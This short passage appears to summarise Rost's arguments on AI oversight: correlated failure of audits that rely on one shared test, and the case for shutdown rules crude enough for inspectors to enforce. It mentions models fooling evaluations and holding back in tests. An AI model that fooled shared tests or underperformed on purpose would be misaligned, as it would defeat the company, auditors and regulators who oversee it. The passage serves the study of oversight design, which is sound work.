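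Another of Rost's findings applies sooner. He argues that checks that are normally independent start to fail together when the gap in ability becomes very large, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. Suppose a company, a private auditor and a government evaluator each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if they rely on the same test, any model that can fool it will get past all three, so together they will still miss one in ten.

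Rost also requires that the people with the power to shut a system down be able to use it with the abilities they have. That favours cruder rules, because an inspector who cannot follow a model's reasoning or tell whether it is holding back in a test can still count the chips in a building and have the electricity cut off.
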